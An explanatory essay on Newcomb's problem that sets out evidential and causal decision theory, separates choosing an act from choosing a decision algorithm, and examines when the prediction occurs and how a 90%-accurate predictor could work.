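# Choice in the Moment and Choice of Decision Algorithm in Newcomb-Style Problems

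## Newcomb's problem and the two questions in it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A person faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor forecast the person's choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The person knows these rules but not the forecast.

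| | Opaque box full (forecast: one-boxing) | Opaque box empty (forecast: two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If K is the small sum and M is the large one, the bottom row contains M + K and K. The $0 and $1,001,000 payoffs occur only when the predictor is wrong.

The table supports two opposing arguments. The first is that taking both boxes pays more whatever the opaque box holds, because the second row is $1,000 better in each column. The second is that a good predictor is seldom wrong, and if we ignore its mistakes, people who take one box leave with $1,000,000 while people who take both leave with $1,000.

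William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem. Benford (2010), who published several papers with him, reports that Newcomb did so to test his own ideas and would have taken only the opaque box, because he saw no point in fighting "a God-like being". The philosopher Robert Nozick first published the problem in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). He asked readers to imagine a being that had often predicted their own choices correctly, and other people's choices in this very situation, so that they felt almost certain it would be right again. In a later version, on the LessWrong forum's reference page *Newcomb’s Problem*, the predictor is an alien called Omega with no errors in perhaps 67 earlier trials. The page also gives Newcomb's own rule against evading the prediction, which leaves the opaque box empty if the person tries to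 decide by flipping a coin.

The example used from here on has a much less accurate predictor, which is right 90% of the time. Its accuracy, R, is the probability that the forecast is correct given the act the person takes, and R is 0.9 for both one-boxers and two-boxers. This definition comes from the statistician Radford Neal. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) also lists conditions that most writers leave unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Nobody can change the contents of the boxes once they are set, and the person has ample time to think. She cares only about the money, and each additional dollar is worth as much to her as the last. She plays only once, so she has no reason to build a reputation. She also knows nothing about herself that, given her choice, should make her think the predictor is more or less likely to be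 right. For example, R is still 0.9 if she knows that she has a headache or that she hated her decision theory course.

These conditions rule out ordinary reasons for leaving the $1,000, which would need no theory to explain. For example, a person who expected to play again would have such a reason.

### Two rules for judging an act

The "two principles" of Nozick's title are expected utility and dominance. A person following the principle of expected utility weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the act with the highest total. A person following the principle of dominance takes an act that does better than the alternatives in every possible state of the world. The two principles usually agree, and people use both without noticing. In Newcomb's problem they seem to conflict, and philosophers have since developed two theories of rational choice from that conflict.

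Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by the outcome to be expected given that the person takes it. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it can be expected to cause. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, states both in a common notation, taking EDT from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and CDT from David Lewis. Let D(A, full) be the value of the outcome when the person does A and the opaque box is full, and D(A, empty) the value when it is empty. EDT tells her to pick the act with the highest

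V(A) = P(full | A) × D(A, full) + P(empty | A) × D(A, empty)

and CDT tells her to pick the act with the highest

U(A) = P(full) × D(A, full) + P(empty) × D(A, empty).

EDT and CDT differ only in the probabilities they use. EDT uses the conditional probability P(full | A), which is how likely the box is to be full given that she does A. CDT uses the unconditional probability that the box is full, which is the same for both acts. It does so because its states are, by definition, things the act cannot influence, and by the time she chooses, her act cannot influence what is in the opaque box.

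Take EDT first, at R = 0.9. If she takes one box, the chance that it is full is 0.9. If she takes both, the chance is 0.1. So

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,100 + $900 = $101,000.

EDT favours one box by almost $800,000. A much worse predictor would still produce that verdict. In general, V(one box) is R × M, and V(two boxes) is (1 − R) × (M + K) + R × K, which simplifies to (1 − R) × M + K. One-boxing comes out ahead when

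R × M > (1 − R) × M + K

(2R − 1) × M > K

R > 1/2 + K/(2M).

With these sums, K/(2M) is 1,000 divided by 2,000,000, or 0.0005, so the threshold is 0.5005. At exactly that accuracy, both acts have a value of $500,500. At any higher accuracy, EDT recommends leaving the clear box. The quantity 2R − 1 is the gap between the chance of a full box given one-boxing and the chance given two-boxing, and it only has to exceed K/M, a tenth of a percentage point. The problem therefore doesn't need the godlike being of the early versions. A predictor slightly better than a coin toss creates the same conflict, and Neal builds his case on modest predictors that someone could actually use.

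Now CDT. Write p for the probability that the opaque box is full. Then

U(one box) = p × M

U(two boxes) = p × (M + K) + (1 − p) × K = p × M + K.

Two-boxing comes out ahead by K ($1,000) at every value of p. R does not appear in either line, so improving the predictor does not change CDT's advice, which here is the same as dominance reasoning gives.

R affects her estimate of p, because her own plans are evidence about the forecast. If q is her probability that she will take one box, then p = q × R + (1 − q) × (1 − R). If she is sure that she will take both, q is 0 and p is 0.1, and CDT values one box at $100,000 and two at $101,000. If she is sure that she will take one, q is 1 and p is 0.9, and the values are $900,000 and $901,000. So as a CDT chooser becomes more inclined to take one box, she becomes more confident that it contains the $1,000,000, but under CDT she should still take both.

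A woman who has decided to take both boxes can expect $101,000 under both EDT and CDT. The theories differ on what she would get by taking only the opaque box. Under EDT the figure is $900,000, the average winnings of people who take one box. Under CDT it is $100,000, because in her case the opaque box is probably empty and leaving the $1,000 would not fill it.

Neither rule overlooks a fact that the other has noticed. As Huttegger points out, CDT accepts that one-boxing is good evidence of a full box; it denies that this evidence is a reason to one-box. Take the predictor out of the story, so that nothing links the act with the contents, and both rules say to take both boxes. (A few defenders of EDT have argued that a person who reflects hard enough on her own beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence her act could give her, in which case EDT would recommend two boxes as well. The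 calculation above is the standard reading.)

### How people answer

Nozick tried the problem on friends and students. He reported that almost all of them found the answer obvious but that they split about evenly over what it was, and that many on each side thought the other side foolish. Martin Gardner wrote about the problem in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, and his readers' letters favored taking one box by five to two, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Those readers chose to write in, so the ratio isn't a reliable measure of wider opinion. Isaac Asimov wrote that he would take both boxes to assert his free will and snub the predictor, whom he identified with God.

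Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39.0% accepted or leaned toward two boxes and 31.2% toward one. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* lists another 30.8% as giving some other answer (the shares add up to slightly over 100% because people could endorse more than one). These percentages are based on the 1,071 people who answered the question. The other 714 of the 1,785 respondents skipped it or said they were not familiar enough with it. About 418 philosophers therefore favored two boxes, under a quarter of everyone who took the survey.

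Specialists favor two-boxing by a much wider margin. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online breakdown of the same data, shows 73% of decision theorists choosing two boxes and 21% choosing one. This is some evidence that the case for two-boxing holds up under long study, but the sample is 48 people, and a field may attract those already inclined toward its leading theory.

The survey's question, "one box or two boxes?", doesn't specify whether respondents should say what to do once in front of the boxes or what sort of chooser to be. Some of the 31% may have been answering one of these questions and some of the 39% the other, and the figures cannot show how many answered each.

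### The act and the algorithm

"What should you choose?" has two readings. In the first, choice in the moment, the predictor has already acted and the person chooses whether to take one box or two. In the second, choice of algorithm, someone selects the general rule by which the agent will decide. This rule, called a decision algorithm, maps what the agent knows to an act, or to a probability of each act. Anyone can make this selection, at any time.

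"Take whatever adds to my winnings, given what is already in place" is an algorithm in this sense, and so is "leave a small sum alone whenever a good predictor has made a large one depend on predicting that I will". CDT and EDT can also serve as algorithms for a person who follows one of them everywhere. She might settle on her rule after long reflection, years before she hears of Newcomb's problem, or pick it up from her upbringing without ever choosing it. The rule applies to far more than this one problem, so choosing it has wider consequences than choosing a single act.

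Writers in an online debate about the problem in late 2025 made almost the same distinction, between choosing in the moment and choosing what kind of agent to be. One side argued that a perfect predictor leaves the person no real choice in the moment. They said that asking what she should choose once the predictor has gone is like asking which digit a finished circuit board should output. But they held that which algorithm to have is still a real question, because it comes up before the predictor arrives and perfect prediction doesn't undermine it.

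The second claim does not need the first. Somebody who thinks the person in front of the boxes is as free as anyone ever is can still see that "which act?" and "which algorithm?" are different questions with possibly different answers. The first claim is also narrower than it may look. It is about a perfect predictor, and a predictor that errs one time in ten has to be argued about separately. (Some in the debate did extend the claim to any predictor that beats chance however hard a person tries to throw it off.)

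People can confuse the two questions when they argue about Newcomb's problem. Ana says, "You should take both boxes, because the million is already in there or it isn't." Ben answers, "No, you should be the kind of person who takes one, because those are the people who find the million." Ben is treating a claim about what kind of person to be as a reply to Ana's claim about which boxes to take.

Ben is wrong to say "no", because he and Ana could both be right. Ana has recommended an act to someone whose opaque box the predictor has already filled or left empty. Ben has recommended a standing way of deciding, because of how a predictor responds to people who have it. Ana might agree that a year ago she would have paid a lot of money to become a reliable one-boxer, and add that it is now too late for that to affect the prediction.

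Part of the disagreement is still real. If Ana asks Ben what to do now, with the boxes in front of her, and he still says to take one box, they disagree about the act. EDT and CDT disagree in the same way, since both formulas rank acts and apply after the predictor has finished. Separating the questions clears up the confusion between Ana and Ben but doesn't resolve the dispute between EDT and CDT.

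Some people think the line between the two questions is in the wrong place. The LessWrong reference page describes a family of "logical" decision theories, including functional and updateless decision theory (FDT and UDT), which tell an agent to decide as though she were selecting the output of her own algorithm. On that view, a person in front of the boxes is already running some algorithm, and her decision settles what it produces, including whatever the predictor worked out about it beforehand. Critics reply that this decision isn't part of the story. The boxes are ready when the story starts, and she has to choose an act. It seems she would have had to select her algorithm earlier for the predictor to take it into account.

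Deciding between these positions takes five steps, in order. The first is to date the prediction and each choice, because only what happens before the prediction can causally influence it. The second is to establish how the predictor makes its forecasts and what the 90% is a percentage of. The third, which depends on the first two, is to ask whether the person still has a choice after the predictor has filled the boxes and, if she does, which act she should choose. The fourth is to compare how much money the algorithms earn and check that a person could actually come to have the better one, since a rule nobody can adopt is useless as advice. The fifth is to judge whether a good algorithm makes each act it produces a good choice, including an act that leaves $1,000 in a clear box.

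## Placing the prediction and the choices in time

A timeline of a Newcomb-style problem must show at least when the predictor gathers its information, when it fills the boxes, when the person deliberates, and when she acts. In Neal's version, the person first spends a short while in an examination room, where the predictor may measure her in any way that doesn't disturb her thinking. After she leaves, the predictor makes its forecast from the examination and perhaps from her history (her age, her grades, where she was born), and fills the boxes. She then enters a deliberation room, where she has pencil, paper and plenty of time before taking one box or both.

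Neal requires that she have ample time to think after the predictor has set the boxes. If she did all her thinking earlier, it might influence the forecast, and EDT and CDT might then agree. For the same reason, he dismisses a proposal to build a predictor from brain recordings that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. It would leave her less than half a second between the forecast and the choice.

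Her influence over the contents of the opaque box ends once the predictor has all the information it will use, which can be before it fills the boxes. Suppose the predictor scans her brain on Wednesday and fills the boxes on Thursday. If she changes her mind on Wednesday night, both boxes are still empty, but her change of mind makes no difference to the forecast. The filling could even come after her choice. If she names her boxes on Friday and a clerk who knows only Wednesday's forecast puts the money in on Saturday, she has no more influence over the opaque box than before. Spohn (2012) points out in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that the causal argument for taking both boxes requires only that the act has no causal influence on the forecast. Putting the forecast before the act just makes this lack of influence obvious.

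### Before and after the scan

In *The Newcomb problem* (2004), Burgess divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has its information. In the first stage, the person can still influence whether the $1,000,000 goes into the opaque box, and she should commit herself to one-boxing to make this as likely as possible. In the second she can't influence it, and Burgess holds that she should take both boxes. He argues that the high expected value of one-boxing rests on evidence she would have only if she took one box, which is hypothetical while she is still deliberating. On the evidence she actually has, he argues, taking both boxes always has the better expected outcome.

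To illustrate the division, suppose the predictor in the running example scans Clara's brain on Wednesday and fills the boxes on Thursday, and Clara chooses on Friday. The only thing that varies is when she first hears of the problem.

Suppose she hears of it on Monday. For the next two days, her thinking can still affect what the scan finds. If she settles on one box and hasn't changed her mind by Friday, she can expect $900,000, against $101,000 if she settles on both. That difference of almost $800,000 gives her a reason on Monday to commit to one box, if she can (people can't always commit themselves just by deciding to). By Friday she can no longer influence the forecast. If she can still take both boxes then, Burgess would tell her to do so.

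Now suppose the scan was part of a routine hospital visit and she first hears of the problem on Friday morning. Her thoughts about it and Burgess's advice to commit both come too late to affect the forecast. The contents of the opaque box still depend on what she was like on Wednesday, including how she generally makes decisions. So the question of which decision algorithm would have been good for her to have on Wednesday has a true answer, even though nobody was asking it then.

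On Friday afternoon Clara faces the same choice in both versions, and on Burgess's view she should get the same advice. The difference is that in the Monday version there was an earlier time when she could have used different advice. (A reader who has just learned of Newcomb's problem, and whom no predictor has examined yet, is in the same position as Clara on Monday.)

### Plans that stop being best

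Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when a person makes it but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between. Halperin, who works on monetary economics, argues in *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* that Newcomb's problem is a case of this and needs no new decision theory.

A teacher, for example, wants her students to learn the material and would rather not spend her weekend marking. On Monday her best plan is to hold an exam on Friday, because the students will study for it. By Friday morning they have studied. The exam would teach them nothing more and would take up her weekend, so her best choice is to cancel it. But if the students know she thinks this way, they won't study. She would have done better to find a way on Monday to make cancelling impossible.

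Her four possible outcomes rank in the same order as the four payoffs in Newcomb's problem. The best is that the students study and she cancels the exam ($1,001,000). The second is that they study and sit the exam ($1,000,000), and the third is that they don't study and she cancels it ($1,000). The worst is that they don't study and she has to mark bad exams ($0). The students are in the predictor's position, since they forecast what she will do and act on the forecast before she does it.

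Central banks have the same difficulty. A bank can raise employment by expanding the money supply unexpectedly, but if people expect the expansion, the result is inflation. The bank therefore wants to commit in advance to leaving the money supply alone, but later wants to break that commitment. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in 1977.

Some plans fail because people's tastes change, as when someone means to eat half a cookie and then eats all of it. The teacher and Clara still want on Friday what they wanted on Monday, but their acts can no longer affect as much. This is why Halperin says that there is no right way to answer Newcomb's problem without specifying when someone is asking. Clara should commit to one box beforehand if she can, but she will want both in the moment.

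This explains how Burgess's two pieces of advice can both be good, but it assumes that Clara does better on Friday by taking both boxes. A follower of EDT will disagree. She values taking one box at $900,000 on both Monday and Friday, so her plan remains best and she has no time-consistency problem to solve. Placing the choices in time shows that a follower of CDT can commit to one box on Monday and want both on Friday without contradicting herself, but it doesn't show that the follower of EDT is making a mistake on Friday.

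### When the decision happens

All of this assumes that Clara decides on Friday. Some people think she decides, or at least begins to decide, before the scan.

One argument to this effect, from the online debate in 2026, starts from the familiar claim that a perfect predictor leaves the person no real choice in the moment. On this view, Clara is only carrying out an earlier decision, though the problem is usually told as if she were making it then. She made the real decision the last time she thought about this problem or a similar one before the scan. That may have been years ago, and she may not have known that any money depended on it.

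A variant in which Clara submits a computer program to choose for her supports the argument. A programmer reads the code and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the program will take that box alone. One-boxers and two-boxers agree that she should submit a one-boxing program. The program might also have to play many rounds, with the programmer filling the boxes based on the code in some rounds and at random in others. If the program can tell which kind of round it is in, both camps agree that it should take one box in the first kind and both boxes in the second. If the computer then breaks down, Clara has to press the keys that her program would have pressed, and the programmer makes her start again if she departs from the code. Both camps would tell her to follow the code. On this view, they disagree about the original problem only because it leaves unclear whether she still has a decision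 to make after the predictor has scanned her.

The agreement about programs is real, but Burgess's two stages already account for it. Clara submits the program before the programmer reads it, so she is in the same position as on Monday, when Burgess too would have her commit to one box. Submitting a program also takes away her chance to revise it. At the keyboard, the programmer's checking has the same effect. On Friday nobody is checking Clara. For the comparison to work, the scan would have to bind her as tightly as the programmer does, and the argument relies on the predictor's perfection to establish that. Clara's predictor is wrong one time in ten, so the argument doesn't cover her case as it stands. (Whether even a perfect forecast would leave her without a choice is a further question.)

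Spohn also puts the decision before the scan, but he doesn't need a perfect predictor. He compares two causal accounts. In the first, Clara decides on Friday, and some earlier fact about her influenced both the forecast and her decision. Spohn accepts that she should then take both boxes. Once she knows what she has decided, carrying it out gives her no further evidence about the earlier fact, and so none about the forecast. In the second, she has already decided by Wednesday, and her decision causes both the forecast and the act. Deciding on one box then helps to put the money in it, so CDT itself would recommend that decision.

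Spohn thinks the early decision is the right way to understand the problem. This is hard to reconcile with the version in which Clara first hears of the boxes on Friday. He answers that people sometimes deliberate and discover that they were committed all along. Most people, for example, have never asked themselves whether there are polar bears in Africa, but their answer was fixed long before anyone raised the question. He admits that it sounds strange to say someone has decided a matter she has never thought about, and that this may be the weak part of his account.

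Spohn's argument is stronger for the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether you drink. Here the scientist has explicitly asked for an early decision. According to Spohn, a person who has truly decided by midnight has also decided not to reopen the question, so she drinks the toxin at noon.

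Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares the same two problems but concludes instead that you can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. The $10,000 is a reason to have the intention at midnight. By noon you have either earned the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. On Spohn's account, you have to refuse to reconsider for the decision to last until noon, when the reason for forming it no longer applies.

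In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) agree with Spohn that Clara should take one box, but they think placing her whole decision at the time of the examination is artificial. They regard a decision as a process that runs from the predictor's examination until the person takes one or both boxes. The person's rationality holds this process together, because a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices mostly fit together over time.

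They compare this with a golf swing. Instructors tell golfers to follow through, although the ball has left the club by then and the follow-through can't affect it. But a golfer can't do the first half of a swing well without going on to the second. Viger and colleagues imagine a golfer with a sore shoulder who reasons that once she has hit the ball, the rest of the swing can only hurt her, so she is better off stopping whether the shot was good or bad. She therefore plans to stop at contact, and she hits one bad shot after another.

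The comparison works well if Clara hears of the problem on Monday. If she plans to take both boxes on Friday, she may already have that plan on Wednesday, when the scan may detect it, just as the golfer's plan to stop spoils her swing before she reaches the ball. The comparison works less well if Clara first hears of the problem on Friday. She is then more like a golfer who first feels a twinge in her shoulder when the ball is already in the air. This golfer had no plan to stop that could have spoiled the shot, and stopping now does no harm.

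Viger and colleagues would answer that Clara's late idea had earlier causes. They accept that she may change her mind several times after the examination, but they hold that there were signs of her final choice and that the predictor was sensitive to them. They make an exception for the case where Clara falls ill and sends a friend whom the predictor has never examined. They think the friend should take both boxes, because the friend's thinking didn't influence the prediction.

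Their view is harder to accept when the prediction is much earlier. If the predictor made the prediction before Clara was born, none of her thinking came before it. Viger and colleagues reply that a chain of causes still runs from what the predictor observed to her final choice, and only the last small part of it is in her mind. That may explain how the predictor could be right. But the comparison with a golf swing no longer helps much, because a golfer must exist before the ball is hit, and Clara did not exist when the prediction was made.

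Neal objects to both accounts because people can reconsider a view and come to quite a different conclusion. He means "can" in the ordinary sense, which doesn't require their choices to be undetermined. Spohn himself, for example, was an "ardent two-boxer" from 1976 and changed his mind decades later, and he notes that Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, changed his mind about the problem several times. If a predictor had scanned Spohn in 1980 and shown him the boxes in 2012, it would be odd to say that his deliberation had merely uncovered the view he held in 1980. Spohn could say that he had been a one-boxer deep down all along, but then it is hard to see what would count as changing one's mind.

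Neal's objection is weaker against Viger and colleagues, who accept that people change their minds and claim only that a good predictor can predict these changes. But predicting a decision doesn't make it happen earlier. Clara's friends may know on Wednesday that she will order the fish on Friday, but she still decides on Friday.

### Arguments that change their date

A common mistake here is to start an argument at one date and finish it at another. For example, someone might tell Clara, "If you settle on one box, the predictor will put a million dollars in it. You want the million. So leave the clear box alone." The first sentence is good advice on Monday, when "will put" is the right tense. The last is about what to do on Friday, when the predictor has either put the money there or not. To keep the whole argument on Friday, the speaker would have to begin, "If you settle on one box, the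 predictor has probably put a million dollars in it." This treats her choice as evidence, which makes the argument the one for EDT. That argument may or may not be right, but it doesn't depend on confusing the dates.

Spohn's argument and that of Viger and colleagues also move from an early date to a later one, but both openly state the claim they rely on, so readers can accept or reject it. Spohn says that a real decision includes a refusal to reconsider, and Viger and colleagues say that a rational person's choices are consistent over time. To find out whether an argument includes such a claim, it helps to label each sentence with the day it concerns and check where the day changes.

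Two-boxers can make the opposite mistake. On Friday, Clara can reasonably say, "The money is already there or it isn't, so there is no point in becoming someone who takes one box." If she says it on Monday, two days before the scan, she passes up a chance to raise her expected winnings from $101,000 to $900,000.

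## Working out how the predictor predicts and what its accuracy means

The predictor examines Clara on Wednesday and is right 90% of the time. Very different procedures fit that description, and they differ in which people they predict wrongly.

A category predictor sorts people into groups. It uses Clara's education, her age and some facts from her history to predict that she will do what people like her usually do. Suppose half the population belongs to groups in which 90% take one box, and the other half belongs to groups in which 90% take both. The predictor will then be right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and wrong about the people who choose differently from most of their group.

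A disposition predictor scans Clara herself to find which act she is inclined toward on Wednesday, then forecasts that act. It cannot foresee what she will think on Thursday night, so its mistakes come from people changing their minds.

A simulation predictor copies Clara's brain in enough detail to run through her thinking in advance, including any doubts she will have on Thursday night, and forecasts whatever the copy chooses. If the copy were perfect, the forecast would always be right. To lower the accuracy to 90%, we can borrow a detail from Neal, who imagines a careless assistant filling some of the boxes wrongly. If the assistant does this at random to one person in ten, the mistakes are unrelated to what those people are like.

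### What the 90% is a percentage of

R, as defined earlier, requires the predictor to correctly predict 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. This is stricter than requiring 90% of all forecasts to be correct, which "right 90% of the time" could also mean. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* writes the requirement for one-boxers as P(predicted 1 / you take 1) = 0.9, where the left side is the probability that the predictor forecast one box given that you took one.

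When most people make the same choice, a predictor can be accurate in one sense but not the other. Suppose 950 of 1,000 people take both boxes. A predictor that forecasts "two boxes" for everyone, without examining anyone, is right 95% of the time.

| | Right about the 50 one-boxers | Right about the 950 two-boxers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts two boxes | 0 | 950 | 95% |
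| Has an accuracy of R = 0.9 | 45 | 855 | 90% |

The predictor with no skill has the better overall record, but it leaves every opaque box empty. One-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. Overall accuracy, however high, does not guarantee that the two theories disagree.

According to Neal, when the philosopher Robert Stalnaker first heard of the problem, he wrongly assumed that nearly everyone would two-box because it was so obviously right, and that a predictor could therefore be about 90% accurate by forecasting two-boxing every time. Neal reports that Levi (1978), in *Newcomb's many problems*, first published in 1975, argued more generally that the solution is indeterminate if "highly accurate" describes the predictor's overall record, as Levi took it to, because EDT needs the accuracy given each act and the overall record doesn't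 supply it. Neal instead states the problem in terms of the accuracy given each act, which measures the predictor's skill whatever the mix of one-boxers and two-boxers.

He also requires that some people take one box and some take both. If everyone who faced the boxes were perfectly rational, they would all make the rational choice, and predicting them would take no skill.

Even when R is 0.9, most forecasts of one kind can be wrong. In the bottom row of the table, the predictor correctly forecasts one-boxing for 45 one-boxers and wrongly forecasts it for 95 two-boxers. It therefore fills 140 opaque boxes, and two-boxers get about two thirds of them. One-boxing is still just as good a sign of a full box, because a one-boxer finds the $1,000,000 nine times in ten and a two-boxer finds it one time in ten.

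### Building a category predictor

Several philosophers have doubted that anyone could face Newcomb's problem in real life. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, calls even the version with a 90% predictor science fiction. José Luis Bermúdez has challenged those who take the problem seriously to describe a case in full, including a convincing account of how a rational person could arrive at the probabilities the problem requires. Neal offers the category predictor to meet that challenge.

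He starts from the premise that groups of people differ, on average, in almost everything, including their fondness for popcorn and their skill at backgammon. It would be a strange coincidence if they all took one box equally often. There is some evidence that they don't. A post on the LessWrong forum, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, reports that philosophers and atheists lean toward taking two boxes, while theists and the forum's members lean toward taking one.

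Broad groups like these contain many people of both kinds, so the predictor combines several facts to define narrower groups. One of Neal's examples is people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four yes-or-no facts give 16 categories. The facts don't need to cause anyone's choice; height, for example, may help only because it is a clue to a person's sex.

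The obvious rule is to forecast whatever most people in a category do, but this usually makes the predictor more accurate about one kind of chooser than the other. Suppose 80% of people are in a category where only 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. The obvious rule is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, the predictor has to randomize, forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 14% of the larger one. Its accuracy is then 77% for both acts, the highest equal accuracy these two categories allow.

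Higher accuracy doesn't require both groups to be nearly unanimous. In another of Neal's cases, a tenth of the population belongs to a category in which 40% take one box, and everyone outside it takes both. The predictor forecasts two boxes for everyone outside the category and one box for a randomly chosen 94% of those inside. It is then right 94% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, even though most of the people it expects to take one box take both.

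The predictor still has to find out how often people in each category take one box. It can't just ask them, because what people say about a hypothetical million dollars may differ from what they do when the money seems real. The forum post's figures have this weakness too. Neal's solution is for the predictor to deceive a large sample of people. It tells them they are facing a real Newcomb problem with, say, an 80% accurate predictor, perhaps bribing others to pose as past participants and vouch for it, and records what they do. If the results wouldn't support real predictions at 80% accuracy, it tries again on new people with a lower claimed accuracy, until it can achieve the accuracy it claims. It may also need to lie to the first few real participants. After that, people can believe the stated accuracy because the predictor has a true record.

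This could fail, because people told that the predictor is 70% accurate might behave in a way that allows only 65%, people told 65% might allow only 60%, and so on down to 50%. Neal thinks this is unlikely because he sees little reason for people to become harder to predict as the claimed accuracy falls. Sampling every category can also be impractical, since twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million categories. The predictor could instead use a simple statistical model to estimate each person's chance of one-boxing, group people by that estimate, and use a fresh sample to measure how often each group actually one-boxes.

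An experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, published in 1992, gives a rough idea of how accurately people's choices can be predicted. Forty people answered several dozen questions about a different kind of game and then faced a small Newcomb problem, with 20 points in one box and either 250 or nothing in the other. The experimenters told them that a program developed at MIT had analysed their earlier answers. They also said that 92% of previous participants who took only the second box had found the 250 points, against 17% of those who took both. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because the experimenters chose the rule using the same 40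 people they tested it on.

He makes a strong case that someone could build a predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate, the point above which EDT recommends taking one box. His case requires only that people's choices vary between groups as their other habits do. It is less clear whether a predictor could reach 90% using ordinary facts about people, and nobody has tried.

### Changes of mind after the scan

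For the disposition predictor, accuracy puts a limit on how many people change their minds. Suppose the scan reads everyone's disposition perfectly on Wednesday, and a share s of people then switch to the other act in a way that nobody could have foreseen. The forecast is wrong about everyone who switches and right about everyone else. So

overall accuracy = 1 − s

and an accuracy of 90% means that exactly 10% of people switch.

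If the scan sometimes misreads people, fewer can be switching. Let d be the probability that it reads a disposition correctly, and suppose that misreadings have nothing to do with later changes of mind. A forecast is right if the scan was correct and the person stayed put, or if the scan was wrong and the person happened to switch to the act it had forecast:

overall accuracy = d × (1 − s) + (1 − d) × s.

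At 90% accuracy, about 5.6% of people switch if d is 95%, and nobody does if d is 90%. So if a predictor of this kind is 90% accurate, at most 10% of people switch in a way it could not foresee. Clara could change her mind five times between Wednesday and Friday without lowering the accuracy, provided she ends up where she started or the predictor can foresee the changes.

Here too, the predictor's overall accuracy can differ from its accuracy among people who choose a given act. Suppose that of 1,000 people, 50 are disposed to take one box and 950 to take both, and that a tenth of each group switches. Then 45 of the first group take one box, as predicted, and so do 95 people who were disposed to take both. Only 45 of these 140 one-boxers (32%) find a full box. The predictor is right about 900 of the 1,000 people, but R for one-boxers is far from 0.9.

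If people's dispositions are evenly divided, a 10% rate of switching in each group gives an R of 0.9 for both acts. In other populations, the two groups would have to switch at different rates to give the same R. In every case, though, 10% of everyone must have switched if the predictor reads dispositions perfectly, because a predictor that is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers is right about 90% of everyone.

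The 10% switching rate describes a population. It doesn't mean that Clara has a 10% chance of switching, because she may be unusually stubborn or unusually easy to persuade. It also doesn't show that the 90% who didn't switch lacked the freedom to do so.

Neal gives an example in which people leave their choice to chance. Half of them take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can always tell which half a person is in is still right only 80% of the time, because it can't foresee how the chance event will turn out.

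### Running the person's thoughts in advance

A predictor could try to raise its accuracy by using more facts about each person, down to the strength of individual connections in her brain. But the more detail it uses, the fewer similar people there are whose past choices it could learn from. Statistics then stop helping, and the predictor has to know how a brain works. Neal concludes that accuracy of around 99.99% would require simulating the person's thoughts in detail. The simulation would have to include the room, since her choice might depend on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation or whether an old memory happens to come back.

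In a world that obeyed classical physics, someone could in principle do this as precisely as they liked. In the actual world, nobody can duplicate a system's exact quantum state without disturbing it, so a perfect simulation is impossible. A very good one might not be, if thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain. Neal's guess, which he describes as somewhat but not highly informed, is that a simulation could in principle be very like the original person but would still, for some people, have a significant chance of choosing differently. (Copying would be easy if the chooser were a computer program in an artificial environment, but he regards that as a different problem from the standard one, which is about human beings.)

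So a simulation predictor can be only 90% accurate even if its assistant isn't careless. It might be right about nearly everyone who has a settled view and little better than chance about people who are almost evenly torn. Clara would then have a reason to put the chance that it predicts her correctly above or below 90%, depending on how torn she feels.

Neal assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious. If the predictor simulates Clara this closely, the simulated Clara would have the same thoughts as the real one, and neither could tell which she was. This uncertainty affects what Clara should do. It also means she can't be sure that the predictor has already filled the boxes, although the problem says she knows it has. Neal says a reader who insists on this condition should conclude that Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible.

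### What she knows about herself

EDT doesn't let Clara use the population's accuracy without further thought. The probability she needs is the chance of a full box given that she takes one box and given everything else she knows, including her upbringing, her headache and the arguments that have just occurred to her. That is why Neal requires that nothing she knows about herself should change her estimate of the accuracy. If B stands for everything she knows, the condition is

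P(forecast correct | one box, B) = P(forecast correct | two boxes, B) = R.

The condition can fail even when the predictor's record is excellent. Viger and colleagues tell a story about a game show on which an oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra asked her only about her course. Her classmates have just scoffed at the previous contestant for taking one box. She takes both, finds the opaque box empty and leaves with $1,000.

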